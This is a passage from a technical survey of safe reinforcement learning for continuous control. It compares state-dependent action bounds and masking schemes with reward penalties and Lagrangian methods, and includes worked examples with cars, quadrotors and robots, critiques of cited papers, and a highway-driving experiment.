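All three functions increase steadily from one limit to the other, so each permitted action corresponds to exactly one normalised action. De Cooman and colleagues use this to show that rescaling doesn't distort the task. They define a new Markov decision process in which the agent chooses ã instead of a. Choosing ã gives the same reward, and the same chance of reaching each next state, as choosing the corresponding a. At this point the two problems are equivalent, because the agent can still reach actions outside the limits by choosing outputs below −1 or above 1. Confining the output to [−1, 1] removes only those actions.

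In the paper's example, actions range from 0 to 1, and linear rescaling maps the policy's outputs, which range from −1 to 1, onto each state's limits. In one state the limits are 0.2 and 1, and actions from 0 to 0.4 can trigger a certain transition. These actions correspond to outputs from −1.5 to −0.5, and the policy can produce only those from −1 to −0.5. In another state the limits are 0.4 and 0.8. The same actions then correspond to outputs from −3 to −1, so the policy can trigger the transition only with its lowest output, −1.

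The best policy for the normalised problem therefore corresponds to the best policy for the original problem among those that respect the limits. However, if the limits exclude the best action in some state, training cannot recover it.

The argument holds only if the interval has non-zero width. If both limits are −0.5, every output produces the action −0.5, so the action no longer determines the output. The system is still as safe as the limits make it, but the critic assigns the same value to every output in that state, which leaves the actor no direction in which to improve. The small constant ε in the pendulum bounds prevents this.

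### Which action the learner remembers

De Cooman and colleagues store the normalised action in memory and train both networks on it. For the learner, the rescaling is then part of the environment. This works with any rescaling function, including ones without a derivative.

The alternative is to count the rescaling as part of the policy and store the action the machine carried out. The critic then estimates the value of physical actions, and the actor's update must multiply the critic's slope by the slope of the rescaling function. This critic might learn faster, since what it learns about driving at 15 metres per second could carry over between states with different limits. De Cooman and colleagues left this version for future work.

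Confusing the policy's output with the transformed action causes errors. Suppose a drone may move between −0.5 and 0.1 metres, and an output of 0.5 produces a move of −0.05. If the program records −0.05 as the policy's output, the learner credits the wrong output, because an output of −0.05 would produce a move of about −0.22. Krasowski and colleagues warn that training on the transformed action can cause such inconsistencies, and report that published masking methods always train on the policy's original output.

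The choice also affects SAC's bonus for randomness. With linear rescaling, the entropy of the physical action equals the entropy of the normalised action plus log((u − l)/2). Shrinking the interval from a width of 2 to a width of 0.2 lowers the physical entropy by 2.3. Unlike a bonus based on normalised actions, one based on physical actions would therefore reward the policy for steering towards states with wide limits, whether or not that helps with the task.

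### One output with many meanings

The drawback of rescaling is that the same network output produces different actions in different states. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its permitted speeds run from 0 to 20. If outputs between −1 and 1 are rescaled linearly to that range, the network must output 0.5 to hold its speed. If the upper limit falls to 16.4, it must output about 0.83 to hold the same speed. The policy therefore has to learn how the limits change as well as how to drive.

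Sudden changes in the limits make this more noticeable. If another car cuts in and the speed limit drops from 30 to 22 metres per second, an unchanged output of 0.5 now maps to 16.5 instead of 22.5, although the car only needed to slow by half a metre per second. Clipping, which Kiemel and colleagues used for their ball-balancing robot arm, would have reduced the speed only to 22. Clipping leaves permitted actions unchanged, but it maps every request beyond a limit to that limit, so the mapping is no longer one-to-one.

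One remedy is to give the network a description of the current constraint alongside the ordinary input, as Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) do in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*. They reason that without this description, the network produces the same internal value for a given input under every constraint, and the final mapping turns that value into different outputs. When they train on labelled examples, they pair each example with many randomly chosen constraints that allow the correct answer, so the network learns to give that answer under all of them. De Cooman and colleagues' limits depend only on the state, so in principle their network can infer them, but it may have to learn something like the braking formula to do so.

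### From boxes to other convex shapes

Krasowski and colleagues' version of continuous action masking starts from the full range of physical actions, A, instead of the interval from −1 to 1. If V is the verified safe box, their formula is

a′ = (a − min A) × (max V − min V)/(max A − min A) + min V

and the program applies it to each component separately. For example, let the full box be [0, 1] × [−1, 2] and the safe box [0.3, 0.7] × [0, 1]. The corner action (1, −1) then becomes (0.7, 0), the matching corner of the safe box.

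This is linear rescaling in different notation. Krasowski and colleagues require the boxes to have the same centre, which leaves the middle action unchanged in every state, but the formula works equally well for off-centre boxes.

The quadrotor's safe actions form a diagonal strip in which the two thrusts differ by at most 0.05, and no box fits this strip well. Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for such shapes. All three assume that the safe set is convex, that a program can compute its centre and boundary points, and that the policy is a probability distribution.

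The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action a, and shrinks the distance from the centre in proportion:

a′ = c + (λ_safe/λ_full)(a − c)

Here λ_safe and λ_full are the distances from the centre, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action space. With thrusts between 0 and 1 and a centre of (0.5, 0.5), a proposal of (1, 0.6) lies on the edge of the square action space, so it moves to the edge of the safe strip, at about (0.56, 0.51). A proposal of (0.9, 0.9) stays where it is, because the strip and the square end at the same point along the diagonal. The mapping is one-to-one. If the safe set is a zonotope, finding λ_safe requires solving a small convex optimisation problem.

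The ray mask barely changes PPO's learning rule. PPO updates the network to make better-than-average actions more likely, using the gradient of log π(a|s), the logarithm of the action's probability density. Masking multiplies this density by a factor that depends on the safe set but not on the network's weights. In the logarithm, the factor becomes a separate term whose gradient with respect to the weights is zero. PPO can therefore use the gradient for the proposed action a together with the measured benefit of the executed action a′. The same reasoning applies to De Cooman and colleagues' one-dimensional functions.

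The *generator mask* uses the structure of a zonotope, whose points are

c + Gβ, with every component of β between −1 and 1

The policy outputs β, and the columns of G are called generators. For the diagonal strip, we can choose the generators (0.475, 0.475) and (0.025, −0.025), which give a zonotope that covers 97% of the strip. The policy's first output then controls total thrust and its second controls rotation. An output of (1, 1) gives thrusts of 1 and 0.95.

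This mask needs a zonotope with the same number of generators in every state, because the size of a network's output layer is fixed. Its gradient derivation also assumes a Gaussian policy. A Gaussian is unbounded, so the implementation must keep β between −1 and 1, or the action is no longer guaranteed to stay inside the zonotope.

If there are as many generators as action components and none is redundant, the mapping is one-to-one and the gradient is again that of the original policy. With more generators, different outputs can produce the same action. In one dimension with generators 0.3 and 0.2, the outputs (1, −1) and (0.2, 0.2) both give 0.1. The learner then has to use the distribution of the executed action, which is a Gaussian with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the policy's output. The gradient with respect to μ is

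Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a′ − c − Gμ)

The term on the right measures how far the executed action is from the average action, and the factor Gᵀ distributes the correction among the outputs. Every action in the zonotope remains reachable, so the extra generators don't make the best permitted policy worse.

Stolz and colleagues state that the ray and generator masks are equivalent to Krasowski and colleagues' formula when the safe sets are intervals, but for the ray mask this holds in general only with a single action component. If the full box is [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and only the second component is limited further, to ±0.1, the box formula maps (1, 1) to (1, 0.1). The ray mask preserves direction and maps it to (0.1, 0.1). With the ray mask, a tight limit on one component therefore also shrinks the other, which safety does not require.

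A close relative of the ray mask appeared three years earlier. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, wanted batteries and wind turbines to help stabilise the frequency of an electricity grid without ever leaving safe limits. They describe the safe set by its flat faces, as all actions w with Fᵢᵀw ≤ gᵢ for every face i. If the set contains zero in its interior, the *gauge* of a vector v is

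γ(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢᵀv / gᵢ)

It equals 1 on the edge of the set and 0.5 halfway there. The network outputs a point v in the cube from −1 to 1, and the *gauge map* rescales it to

(‖v‖/γ(v)) × v

where ‖v‖ is the size of v's largest component. The point keeps its direction, and a point 80% of the way to the edge of the cube lands 80% of the way to the edge of the safe set. Tabas and Zhang prove that the mapping is one-to-one.

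Safe sets often don't contain zero, so the method first shifts the set by an action known to be safe. Tabas and Zhang take this action from a linear controller that keeps the system inside its invariant set. The method then applies the gauge map to the shifted set and adds the linear controller's action back. A network output of zero therefore reproduces the linear controller, so the best policy in this family is at least as good as that controller. When the action has one component, the result is De Cooman and colleagues' piecewise linear function, except that the anchor can change with the state.

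For the thrust example with a shift of (0.5, 0.5), an output of (1, 0.2) has a gauge of 0.8/0.05 = 16. The action is (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 0.2)/16, or about (0.56, 0.51), the same as under the ray mask. The calculation needs one division per face and no optimisation. Tabas and Zhang treat the gauge map as part of the policy, so they can train the network through it with DDPG. They note that if the mapping had no derivative, the learner would have to estimate its effect from data.

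Brosowsky and colleagues work with the corners of the safe set instead of its faces. Their network produces a positive weight for each corner, with the weights adding up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. If the safe set is convex, this average always lies inside it. The average can come arbitrarily close to a corner but never reach it. The mapping is usually not one-to-one. For example, the middle of a square is the equal average of all four corners and also of two opposite ones. The method also requires a fixed number of corners, and even a plain box in seven dimensions has 128.

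### Cutting the distribution instead of moving the action

Stolz and colleagues' *distributional mask* doesn't move actions at all. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest, which extends the truncated Gaussian to any convex shape:

π′(a|s) = π(a|s)/Z for safe actions, and 0 otherwise

Z is the probability that the original policy would choose a safe action. Safe actions keep the same meaning from state to state, which they do not under rescaling.

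Sampling and computing Z are the difficult steps. Stolz and colleagues draw an action using a random walk called hit-and-run. From a point inside the set, the program picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the set on either side, and draws a new point from the truncated distribution along that segment. It repeats this N³ times for N action components, or 8 times for two components and 216 for six.

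The gradient now has two terms, because Z depends on the network's weights:

∇log π′(a|s) = ∇log π(a|s) − ∇log Z

Stolz and colleagues could not compute the gradient of Z for zonotopes, so they treated Z as a constant and dropped the second term. This can make the learner move in the wrong direction. For example, the earlier curve has its centre at 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.3 and limits of ±1. If an action of 0.8 turns out well, the shortened gradient lowers the centre, because 0.8 is below it. But the average action under the truncated curve is 0.72, so 0.8 is above average, and the full gradient correctly raises the centre.

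Stolz and colleagues (2025) restore the missing term. For interval bounds and a Gaussian with independent components, Z and the entropy have exact formulas. For other convex sets, their method computes Z for the largest box that fits inside the set and the smallest box that encloses it, and the true value lies between the two. The method's estimate is a weighted average, with weight 1 − 1/2ᵈ on the inner box's value and 1/2ᵈ on the outer box's, where d is the number of action components. This estimate can be far off when the boxes fit the set poorly. If the policy is uniform over the square of thrusts, the true Z for the diagonal strip is 0.0975, while the inner box gives 0.0025, the outer box gives 1, and the weighted average is about 0.25.

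The experiments covered two obstacle tasks, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, and a quadrotor, with ten training runs per algorithm. With interval bounds, policies using the exact formulas did well in the two-dimensional task and on the quadrotor, while those using the shortened gradient and the entropy of the untruncated curve failed. The results for other convex sets were less consistent. On the quadrotor with PPO, the uncorrected version scored slightly better than the approximations. The outer box was the least accurate estimate of Z in tests with three or more action components, yet it often led to the best policies. Stolz and colleagues suggest that a slight overestimate protects against numerical problems when Z is very small.

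To speed up sampling, the program first draws from the original curve up to 100 times and keeps the first safe action. If all the draws are unsafe, it switches to hit-and-run sampling. How often it switches depends on Z, the probability that a single draw is safe. With Z = 0.0975 it almost never switches, but with Z = 0.001 it switches about 90% of the time.

Hit-and-run can be used with SAC by writing each action as the centre plus scaled noise, and drawing the noise from a region that corresponds to the safe set. That region moves whenever the centre moves, so the noise depends on the policy. A derivative that treats the noise as fixed would imply that raising the centre by 0.1 raises every action by 0.1, even one already at its upper limit.

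### Passing on the left or the right

Allowing the policy to pass an obstacle on either side requires two separate safe intervals, a case that De Cooman and colleagues leave to future research. A continuous function cannot map one interval onto two separate ones without also covering the gap between them, so a method that offers both sides and never enters the gap must use a discontinuous mapping.

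*Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning for obstacle avoidance*, a master's thesis by Grams (2023), compares several ways of making that jump. The simplest is to push the safe intervals together, rescale the output onto the joined interval, and then move the pieces back. Suppose a vehicle can steer between −90 and 90 degrees, and an obstacle blocks everything between −30 and 20. The safe intervals are 60 and 70 degrees wide, so the joined interval is 130 degrees wide. An output of −0.08 gives about −30 degrees, and an output of −0.07 gives about 20. The mapping never produces an unsafe angle, but a tiny change in the output near the join can switch the vehicle from one side of the obstacle to the other. Near that point, the critic's slope is a poor guide to which side is better.

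Another of Grams's methods divides the action range into fixed bins. The actor proposes one action per bin, the critic scores the proposals, and the program rules out every bin that contains any unsafe action. With nine bins of 20 degrees, the one from 10 to 30 degrees is ruled out, although half of it is safe. Smaller bins would exclude fewer safe actions, but the actor would have to produce more proposals.

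Grams's third method, MPS-TD3, runs the actor once for each safe interval instead of using fixed bins. The actor receives the interval's limits as an extra input, and the method rescales each output linearly. The critic then picks the action with the highest estimated return. The method can handle any number of intervals and process them in parallel. During training, it explores within an interval by adding random noise and across intervals by occasionally choosing one at random. The choice of interval depends entirely on the critic, so an overestimate for one interval can send the vehicle around an obstacle on the wrong side, though still safely.

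Grams tested these methods on an agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles it could not observe directly. When the agent trained without obstacles and first met them afterwards, only masking a fixed list of discrete actions worked well. When obstacles were present during training, which of projection, masking and MPS-TD3 worked best seemed to depend on the task.

Truncation handles separate intervals more naturally, because it can remove the middle of a bell curve and keep both sides. In the procedure from the 2025 paper by Stolz and colleagues, the program computes how much of the original probability falls in each interval, picks an interval with probability proportional to that amount, and then samples inside it. If the steering policy is centred at 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 40 degrees, it goes left about 42% of the time and right about 58%. It can therefore try both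 sides without the network representing two separate peaks.

The entropy of such a policy is the entropy of its choice of interval plus the average entropy within the intervals, weighted by the probability of picking each one. The paper's formula omits these weights. For two equally likely intervals of length 2 with uniformly distributed actions, it gives log 8 instead of the correct log 4. The paper's experiments did not use unions of intervals, so the error does not affect their results, but it would distort SAC's entropy bonus in any program that copied the formula.

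When an action has several components, the safe set can have a hole or a notch that a small number of boxes can't describe well. The hit-and-run method doesn't apply to non-convex sets like these, so the remaining option is to sample repeatedly from the original distribution until an action falls in the safe set. Stolz and colleagues advise limiting the number of attempts and using a known safe action if they all fail, though this introduces some bias into learning.

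### Learned mappings

A neural network can also learn the mapping. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, a generator learns to spread its actions evenly over the feasible set, so that every part of the set is equally easy for the policy to reach. Separate regions of feasible actions lie next to each other in the generator's input space, so a policy that uses a single Gaussian there can produce actions in more than one region. In a path-planning task for an aircraft that cannot stop, the policy's actions were spread over two separate regions early in training and were usually concentrated in one by the end.

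The generator is a continuous function, so its outputs have to cross the gap between regions. In the path-planning task, it produced a few actions in that gap. More training can make such actions rarer but cannot eliminate them.

The learner in this method stores the generator's input, not the resulting action. Training on the action would require PPO to estimate the action's probability, which takes a lot of computation because the generator is not exactly one-to-one. SAC's critic would never have been trained on infeasible actions, so its slope near the edge of the feasible set would be unreliable. Preliminary tests of that version of SAC showed no advantage over the standard algorithm.

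*Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (Hochuli, Miele and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler learned mapping to draw graphs whose edges must not cross. A neural network computes a scale and a shift for the current state, applies them to the policy's Gaussian output, and passes the result through tanh. As long as the scale is not zero, the mapping is one-to-one, so PPO can compute the exact probability of each action. But because tanh still covers the whole interval from −1 to 1, the learned scale and shift make unsafe values less likely without ruling any of them out.

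### Who used such bounds first

At least four papers applied state-dependent action bounds before De Cooman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

In March 2020, Brosowsky and colleagues described a car-following controller whose acceleration had to stay within a safe interval at each step. A weighted average of an interval's two corners is the same as a linear rescaling of a tanh output. The two robot-arm papers followed that year. In June, Kiemel and colleagues clipped accelerations to their limits, and in November, Kiemel and Kröger used the same linear function as De Cooman and colleagues in a policy trained with PPO. Tabas and Zhang's gauge map appeared in October 2021 and includes the piecewise linear function as a special case.

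Compared with these papers, De Cooman and colleagues' contribution is narrower than they claimed, but it includes the hyperbolic function and an explicit account of how bounds prune the decision problem. Krasowski and colleagues also claim too much when they say they were the first to formulate continuous action masking, since their own survey lists work by Brosowsky and colleagues and by Tabas and Zhang under action masking.

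## Penalising unsafe actions in the reward

Someone has to work out an action bound before a policy can use it. A reward penalty needs only a way to recognise a violation once it has happened, such as a collision flag in a simulator. The learner then trains on

r′ = r − w × c

where r is the task reward, c is a cost for unsafe behaviour in that step (often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), and w is a weight. The learning algorithm itself doesn't need to change.

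### Learning from violations

In the earlier example, a car 50 metres from a stalled lorry held its speed for one more second and could then no longer avoid a crash. If the crash brings a penalty of 100, the penalty arrives two steps after the mistake. The critic first learns a low value for the last action before the crash. Its estimate for each action depends on its estimate for the next one, so repeated updates pass the penalty back to the mistake. With γ = 0.99, about 98% of the penalty reaches it. The critic's curve at 50 metres then falls as speed increases, and the actor starts to choose lower speeds.

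This learning usually starts with a crash, because until then the critic has only been trained on data in which driving faster earns more. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that engineers often know which states are dangerous, but that model-free learners typically can't use this knowledge and have to enter some of those states first. A penalty doesn't provide what a learner needs to avoid violations from the first run. According to Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, the learner needs one safe course of action to start with and information about which states each action can lead to.

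Thomas and colleagues reduce real violations by having the policy make most of them in a learned model instead. Their method fits the model to real experience, then trains the policy partly on predicted runs of up to 10 steps, with a heavy penalty for predicted failures. On four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or hitting their heads, it matched or beat the rewards of several model-free methods with far fewer violations. Some real violations remained because the method has to collect data before its model is accurate enough to be useful.

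### When the penalty is too small

Suppose each second of a journey costs 1. The safe route takes 20 seconds. A shortcut takes 10 seconds but ends in a crash 1% of the time. With a crash penalty of P and no discounting, the expected returns are

safe route: −20

shortcut: −10 − 0.01 × P

The shortcut's average penalty equals its saving at P = 1,000. Any smaller penalty makes the shortcut optimal, so a learner that takes it is solving the problem correctly as written. For example, a penalty of 500 is 500 times the cost of one second, but it adds only 5 to the average cost of the shortcut, which saves 10.

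Even if the penalty is large enough, the agent can't learn from it until a crash appears in the data. At P = 2,000 the shortcut loses 30 units of reward on average, but 99 trips in 100 lose only 10. The agent has about a 37% chance of making 100 trips without a crash, and until the first crash the shortcut appears to lose half as much reward as the safe route.

### When the penalty is too large

Setting the penalty P to a very large value, such as a million, would do no harm if the learner could compute exact values, but it can interfere with learning in practice because a real learner has to explore and approximate.

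The car may also be able to stay parked, receiving a reward of −1 per second until it arrives. At γ = 0.99, parking forever has a discounted return of −100, while the 20-second safe route has a return of about −18. With a crash penalty of a million, parking looks better once the estimated chance of a crash on the safe route exceeds about 0.01%. A car that is still learning to steer crashes far more often than that, so it may settle on parking and never collect the experience that would show careful driving to be safe.

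A large penalty also makes the critic's value estimates less accurate, because one network has to represent values from 0 down to −1,000,000. An error of 0.01% of that range is 100, much more than the difference between a good route and a slow one. The network also generalises between similar actions, so a crash at 25 metres per second can lower its estimate for a safe speed of 20.

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theory allows any larger one. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning of the task.

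### How large it has to be

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic systems. The theory assumes that once a violation has become unavoidable, it follows within H steps. It charges a penalty C at every step from the violation onwards. An unsafe action can therefore earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C ever after, while a safe action leads to at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action always has the higher value if

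C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty C must exceed about 1.11. Applying a penalty of that size at every later step is equivalent to a single penalty of about 111.

The shortcut requires a single penalty of about 956 with the same discounting. The formula doesn't cover this case because the crash is random, and a penalty that applies only 1% of the time has to be much larger. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random systems, but it is flawed. They call an action dangerous if the probability that it eventually leads to a violation is at least p, and assume that any dangerous action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequality can give a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than p, yet they also state that q cannot exceed p. The argument would need a clear gap between the risks of safe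 and dangerous actions.

Massiani and colleagues also assume a deterministic system with bounded rewards, and a limit T on how long a doomed system can take to fail. They charge the penalty once, at failure. Their sufficient threshold in discrete time is

p* = (B + δ/γ − V)/γᵀ

B is an upper limit on the reward that a system can collect before it fails, once failure is unavoidable. The term δ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the safe region minus the lowest reward for one that stays inside. V is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in which safety is still possible. When the penalty exceeds p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as the best safe policy.

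Because of the division by γᵀ, slower failures need larger penalties to deter them. If a crash can take 30 steps to happen, the division multiplies the required penalty by about 1.35 at γ = 0.99 and by about 24 at γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, and gains 1 point per second while falling off the near end. With a discounting time constant of one second, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall takes one second and about 295 if it takes five.

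A penalty therefore works better if it comes early. For the car, this would mean applying the penalty when the stopping distance first exceeds the gap to the lorry, rather than when the car hits it. But this requires knowing how well the brakes work, which is the kind of knowledge that penalties otherwise don't require.

The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the exact resting point and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite passing that distance too fast to avoid crashing or drifting out of range also collected reward.

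For random systems, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose the penalty

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

where D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish, and K is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. They assume no discounting and that a violation ends the run. For the shortcut, D = 20 and K = 0.01, so the formula gives 2,000. This is enough, but it is twice the true threshold. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, and the shortcut is a counterexample, since 1,500 already makes the safe route optimal.

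D and K are hard to measure, so their algorithm replaces the penalty with the range of values the critic has estimated so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal, with any collision ending the run. The algorithm failed far less often than an ordinary learner and two constrained ones, but it earned less reward.

### When no finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty can fail when a crash can be delayed without limit. Suppose that, for every number n, some action earns an extra point now and leads unavoidably to a crash n steps later. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of a million deters these actions up to n = 131. At n = 132 the discounted penalty is only 0.91, less than the point gained, so it no longer deters the action. A larger penalty only raises the cut-off. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth models of physical systems often predict unlimited delays, even where the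 real machine would fail quickly.

A penalty cannot remove a risk that every policy shares. If the car also crashed once in 1,000 trips on the safe route, a penalty above about 1,111 would make the learner choose that route, but the car would still crash at that rate. No policy could satisfy a hard constraint against crashing in this case.

A penalty can also fail when the safety limit permits some risk. Suppose at most one trip in 200 may end in a crash. The best policy then takes the shortcut on a random half of its trips. With a penalty below 1,000 the learner always takes the shortcut, and with a penalty above 1,000 it never does. At exactly 1,000 every mixture has the same value, so the reward does not favour taking the shortcut half the time. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a similar two-action example.

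Even where a sufficient penalty exists, these theorems apply only to optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network approximates the values.

### Adjusting the weight during training

It is often easier to say how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable than to choose a weight. A constrained Markov decision process states the problem in that form:

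maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The usual solution method combines the two in a *Lagrangian*,

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is a weight called the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a fixed λ, the term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so the learner is simply training on r − λc. The difference from an ordinary penalty is that the program also adjusts λ:

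λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

When the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises at a rate set by the step size η, and when the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

This can go wrong in the shortcut example. Count each crash as 1 and let d = 0.005, or one crash in 200 trips. While λ is below 1,000, the learner takes the shortcut, and λ rises because the crash rate of 0.01 is over the limit. Once λ passes 1,000, the learner switches to the safe route, the crash rate drops to zero, and λ falls until the learner switches back. The average crash rate over many cycles can meet the limit, but each policy either crashes at twice the allowed rate or is slower than necessary.

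Neural network policies change more gradually, but the multiplier still lags behind them. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* attributes violations during training to this oscillation and overshoot. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost. The paper uses a method from industrial control to add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, so λ responds sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. It treats both earlier updates as special cases and reports less oscillation in simulation.

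The largest recent comparison, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), finds no clear winner. It covers 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot benchmarks. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* selects from the same benchmarks, agents incur costs for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. Spoor and colleagues first trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. They then compared the standard update with the three-term update at two cost limits per task.

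The best weight depended heavily on the task. Which update did better depended on the cost limit, even within a single task, partly because tightening the limit slightly reduces return much more where the curve of return against cost is steep than where it is flat. A comparison at a single limit can therefore favour a method that would do worse at another.

Other results suggest that weights don't transfer well. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The learner kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return up to a multiplier of 1 in a small navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated four-legged robot. Automatic adjustment still requires tuning, because someone has to choose the initial λ and its step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used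 code library, warns that large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations.

### A limit for every state

A limit on expected total cost still allows individual violations, as in the earlier tailgating example. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Safety Gymnasium benchmark is designed around such totals, with a standard limit of 25. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy can meet that limit with 25 unsafe steps in every run.

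Setting d to zero seems to solve this, but λ can then only rise, because the cost is never negative and so J_C(π) − d can't be either. Every violation caused by exploration noise therefore raises the penalty permanently. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, set the limit to zero for three standard constrained algorithms and report that none learned a policy without violations. In the *EigenSafe* (2025) experiments, however, a single multiplier grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

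A *state-wise constraint* applies the limit to every step instead. Zhao and colleagues write it as

C(s, a, s′) ≤ w

for every transition from a state s to a next state s′ that the policy can produce, where w is here the largest permitted cost of one step. Penalty methods generally aim to meet this hard constraint only after convergence.

With one constraint per state, the Lagrangian needs one multiplier per state. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so a second neural network learns the multiplier as a function λ(s). According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the ideal multiplier is zero where the state is safe and the constraint has no effect, finite and positive on the boundary of safety, and infinite where no policy can satisfy the constraint. In the last case the learned multiplier would keep growing, so in practice the program treats any value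 above a threshold as infinite.

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight on an empty road and behind a stalled lorry. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting policy is often too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones. Multiplier networks should avoid this, but they oscillate even more than single multipliers. Raising the multiplier for one dangerous state also raises it for nearby safe states. When the policy then stops visiting the dangerous state, the network can lose the penalty that was keeping the policy away.

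Zhang and colleagues change the method in two ways. Let F(s) be the discounted cost of all future violations from state s. They add a term proportional to F(s)² to the policy's loss, so that the pressure to be safe rises immediately, before the multiplier has caught up. They also compute an explicit target for the multiplier,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where ρ sets the size of the step, and train the network to match it as in ordinary supervised learning. Their proof that this converges to the best safe policy assumes that the networks can represent the functions exactly, and that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy. Neither is likely to hold for a real robot.

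On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each, their method had the best overall combination of return and cost among the algorithms tested. The earlier multiplier network and the single multiplier both oscillated strongly. The three-term update was steadier but often had lower return. In a navigation task, the high values of the learned multipliers spread further around each obstacle as the robot's speed rose, consistent with its longer braking distance.

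In these experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues allowed F(s) to reach 0.1 rather than enforcing a limit of zero, to avoid excessive caution. At their discount factor of 0.99, a state can satisfy that limit even if a violation is certain 230 steps later, or if there is a 10% chance of one immediately. The method distributes the penalty more sensibly between states but doesn't make it a bound.

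### The case for penalties

The main advantage of penalties is that they work where nobody can compute a safe set. A legged robot on loose gravel may be too complicated to model reliably, but a sensor can still detect a fall. A penalty doesn't require an invariant set or an assumption about the worst disturbance. It also doesn't exclude safe actions just because a checking method failed to certify them. Simple penalty methods can also compete with more elaborate ones. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm and found useful policies that met the cost limits.

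A controller trained with reward penalties evaluates one network per decision, as it would without any safety method, whereas a controller with computed bounds may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The extra computation matters for a small drone with a slow processor, or for any system that must make hundreds of decisions a second.

Penalties also suit harms that differ in degree. An engineer can set a penalty of 10 for scraping a kerb, 500 for denting a bumper and far more for hitting a person, or set a separate cost limit for each. A bound only divides actions into permitted and forbidden ones, which gives no guidance once every action is unsafe. When the car can no longer avoid the lorry, a penalty that grows with impact speed still trains the policy to brake fully, so that the car hits the lorry at 10 metres per second instead of 20.

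## Experiments that compare bounds with penalties

In theory, a large enough penalty can make the best policy safe, but a learner may not find that policy. Only a few experiments have compared bounds with penalties when training the same continuous controller.

### Highway driving

De Cooman and colleagues trained three versions of their highway driving agent with TD3. Two had action bounds based on braking distance, one with linear rescaling and one with piecewise linear rescaling. The third had no state-dependent bounds and had to learn safe driving from the penalties in its reward.

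The simulated road was a closed circuit with three lanes. The other vehicles followed fixed rules that roughly imitate human drivers, and some deviated slightly from the speed limit. Each episode lasted 5,000 steps or until the car crashed. De Cooman and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds and evaluated each policy on five episodes at a time, so every point on their graphs averages 50 episodes.

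The bounded policies never crashed in evaluation, even at the start of training. They converged after about 200,000 steps, the equivalent of 40 full episodes. The penalty-only policies took about 800,000 steps to converge. They crashed often at first and never completely stopped crashing. Even the best of them performed worse than the bounded policies.

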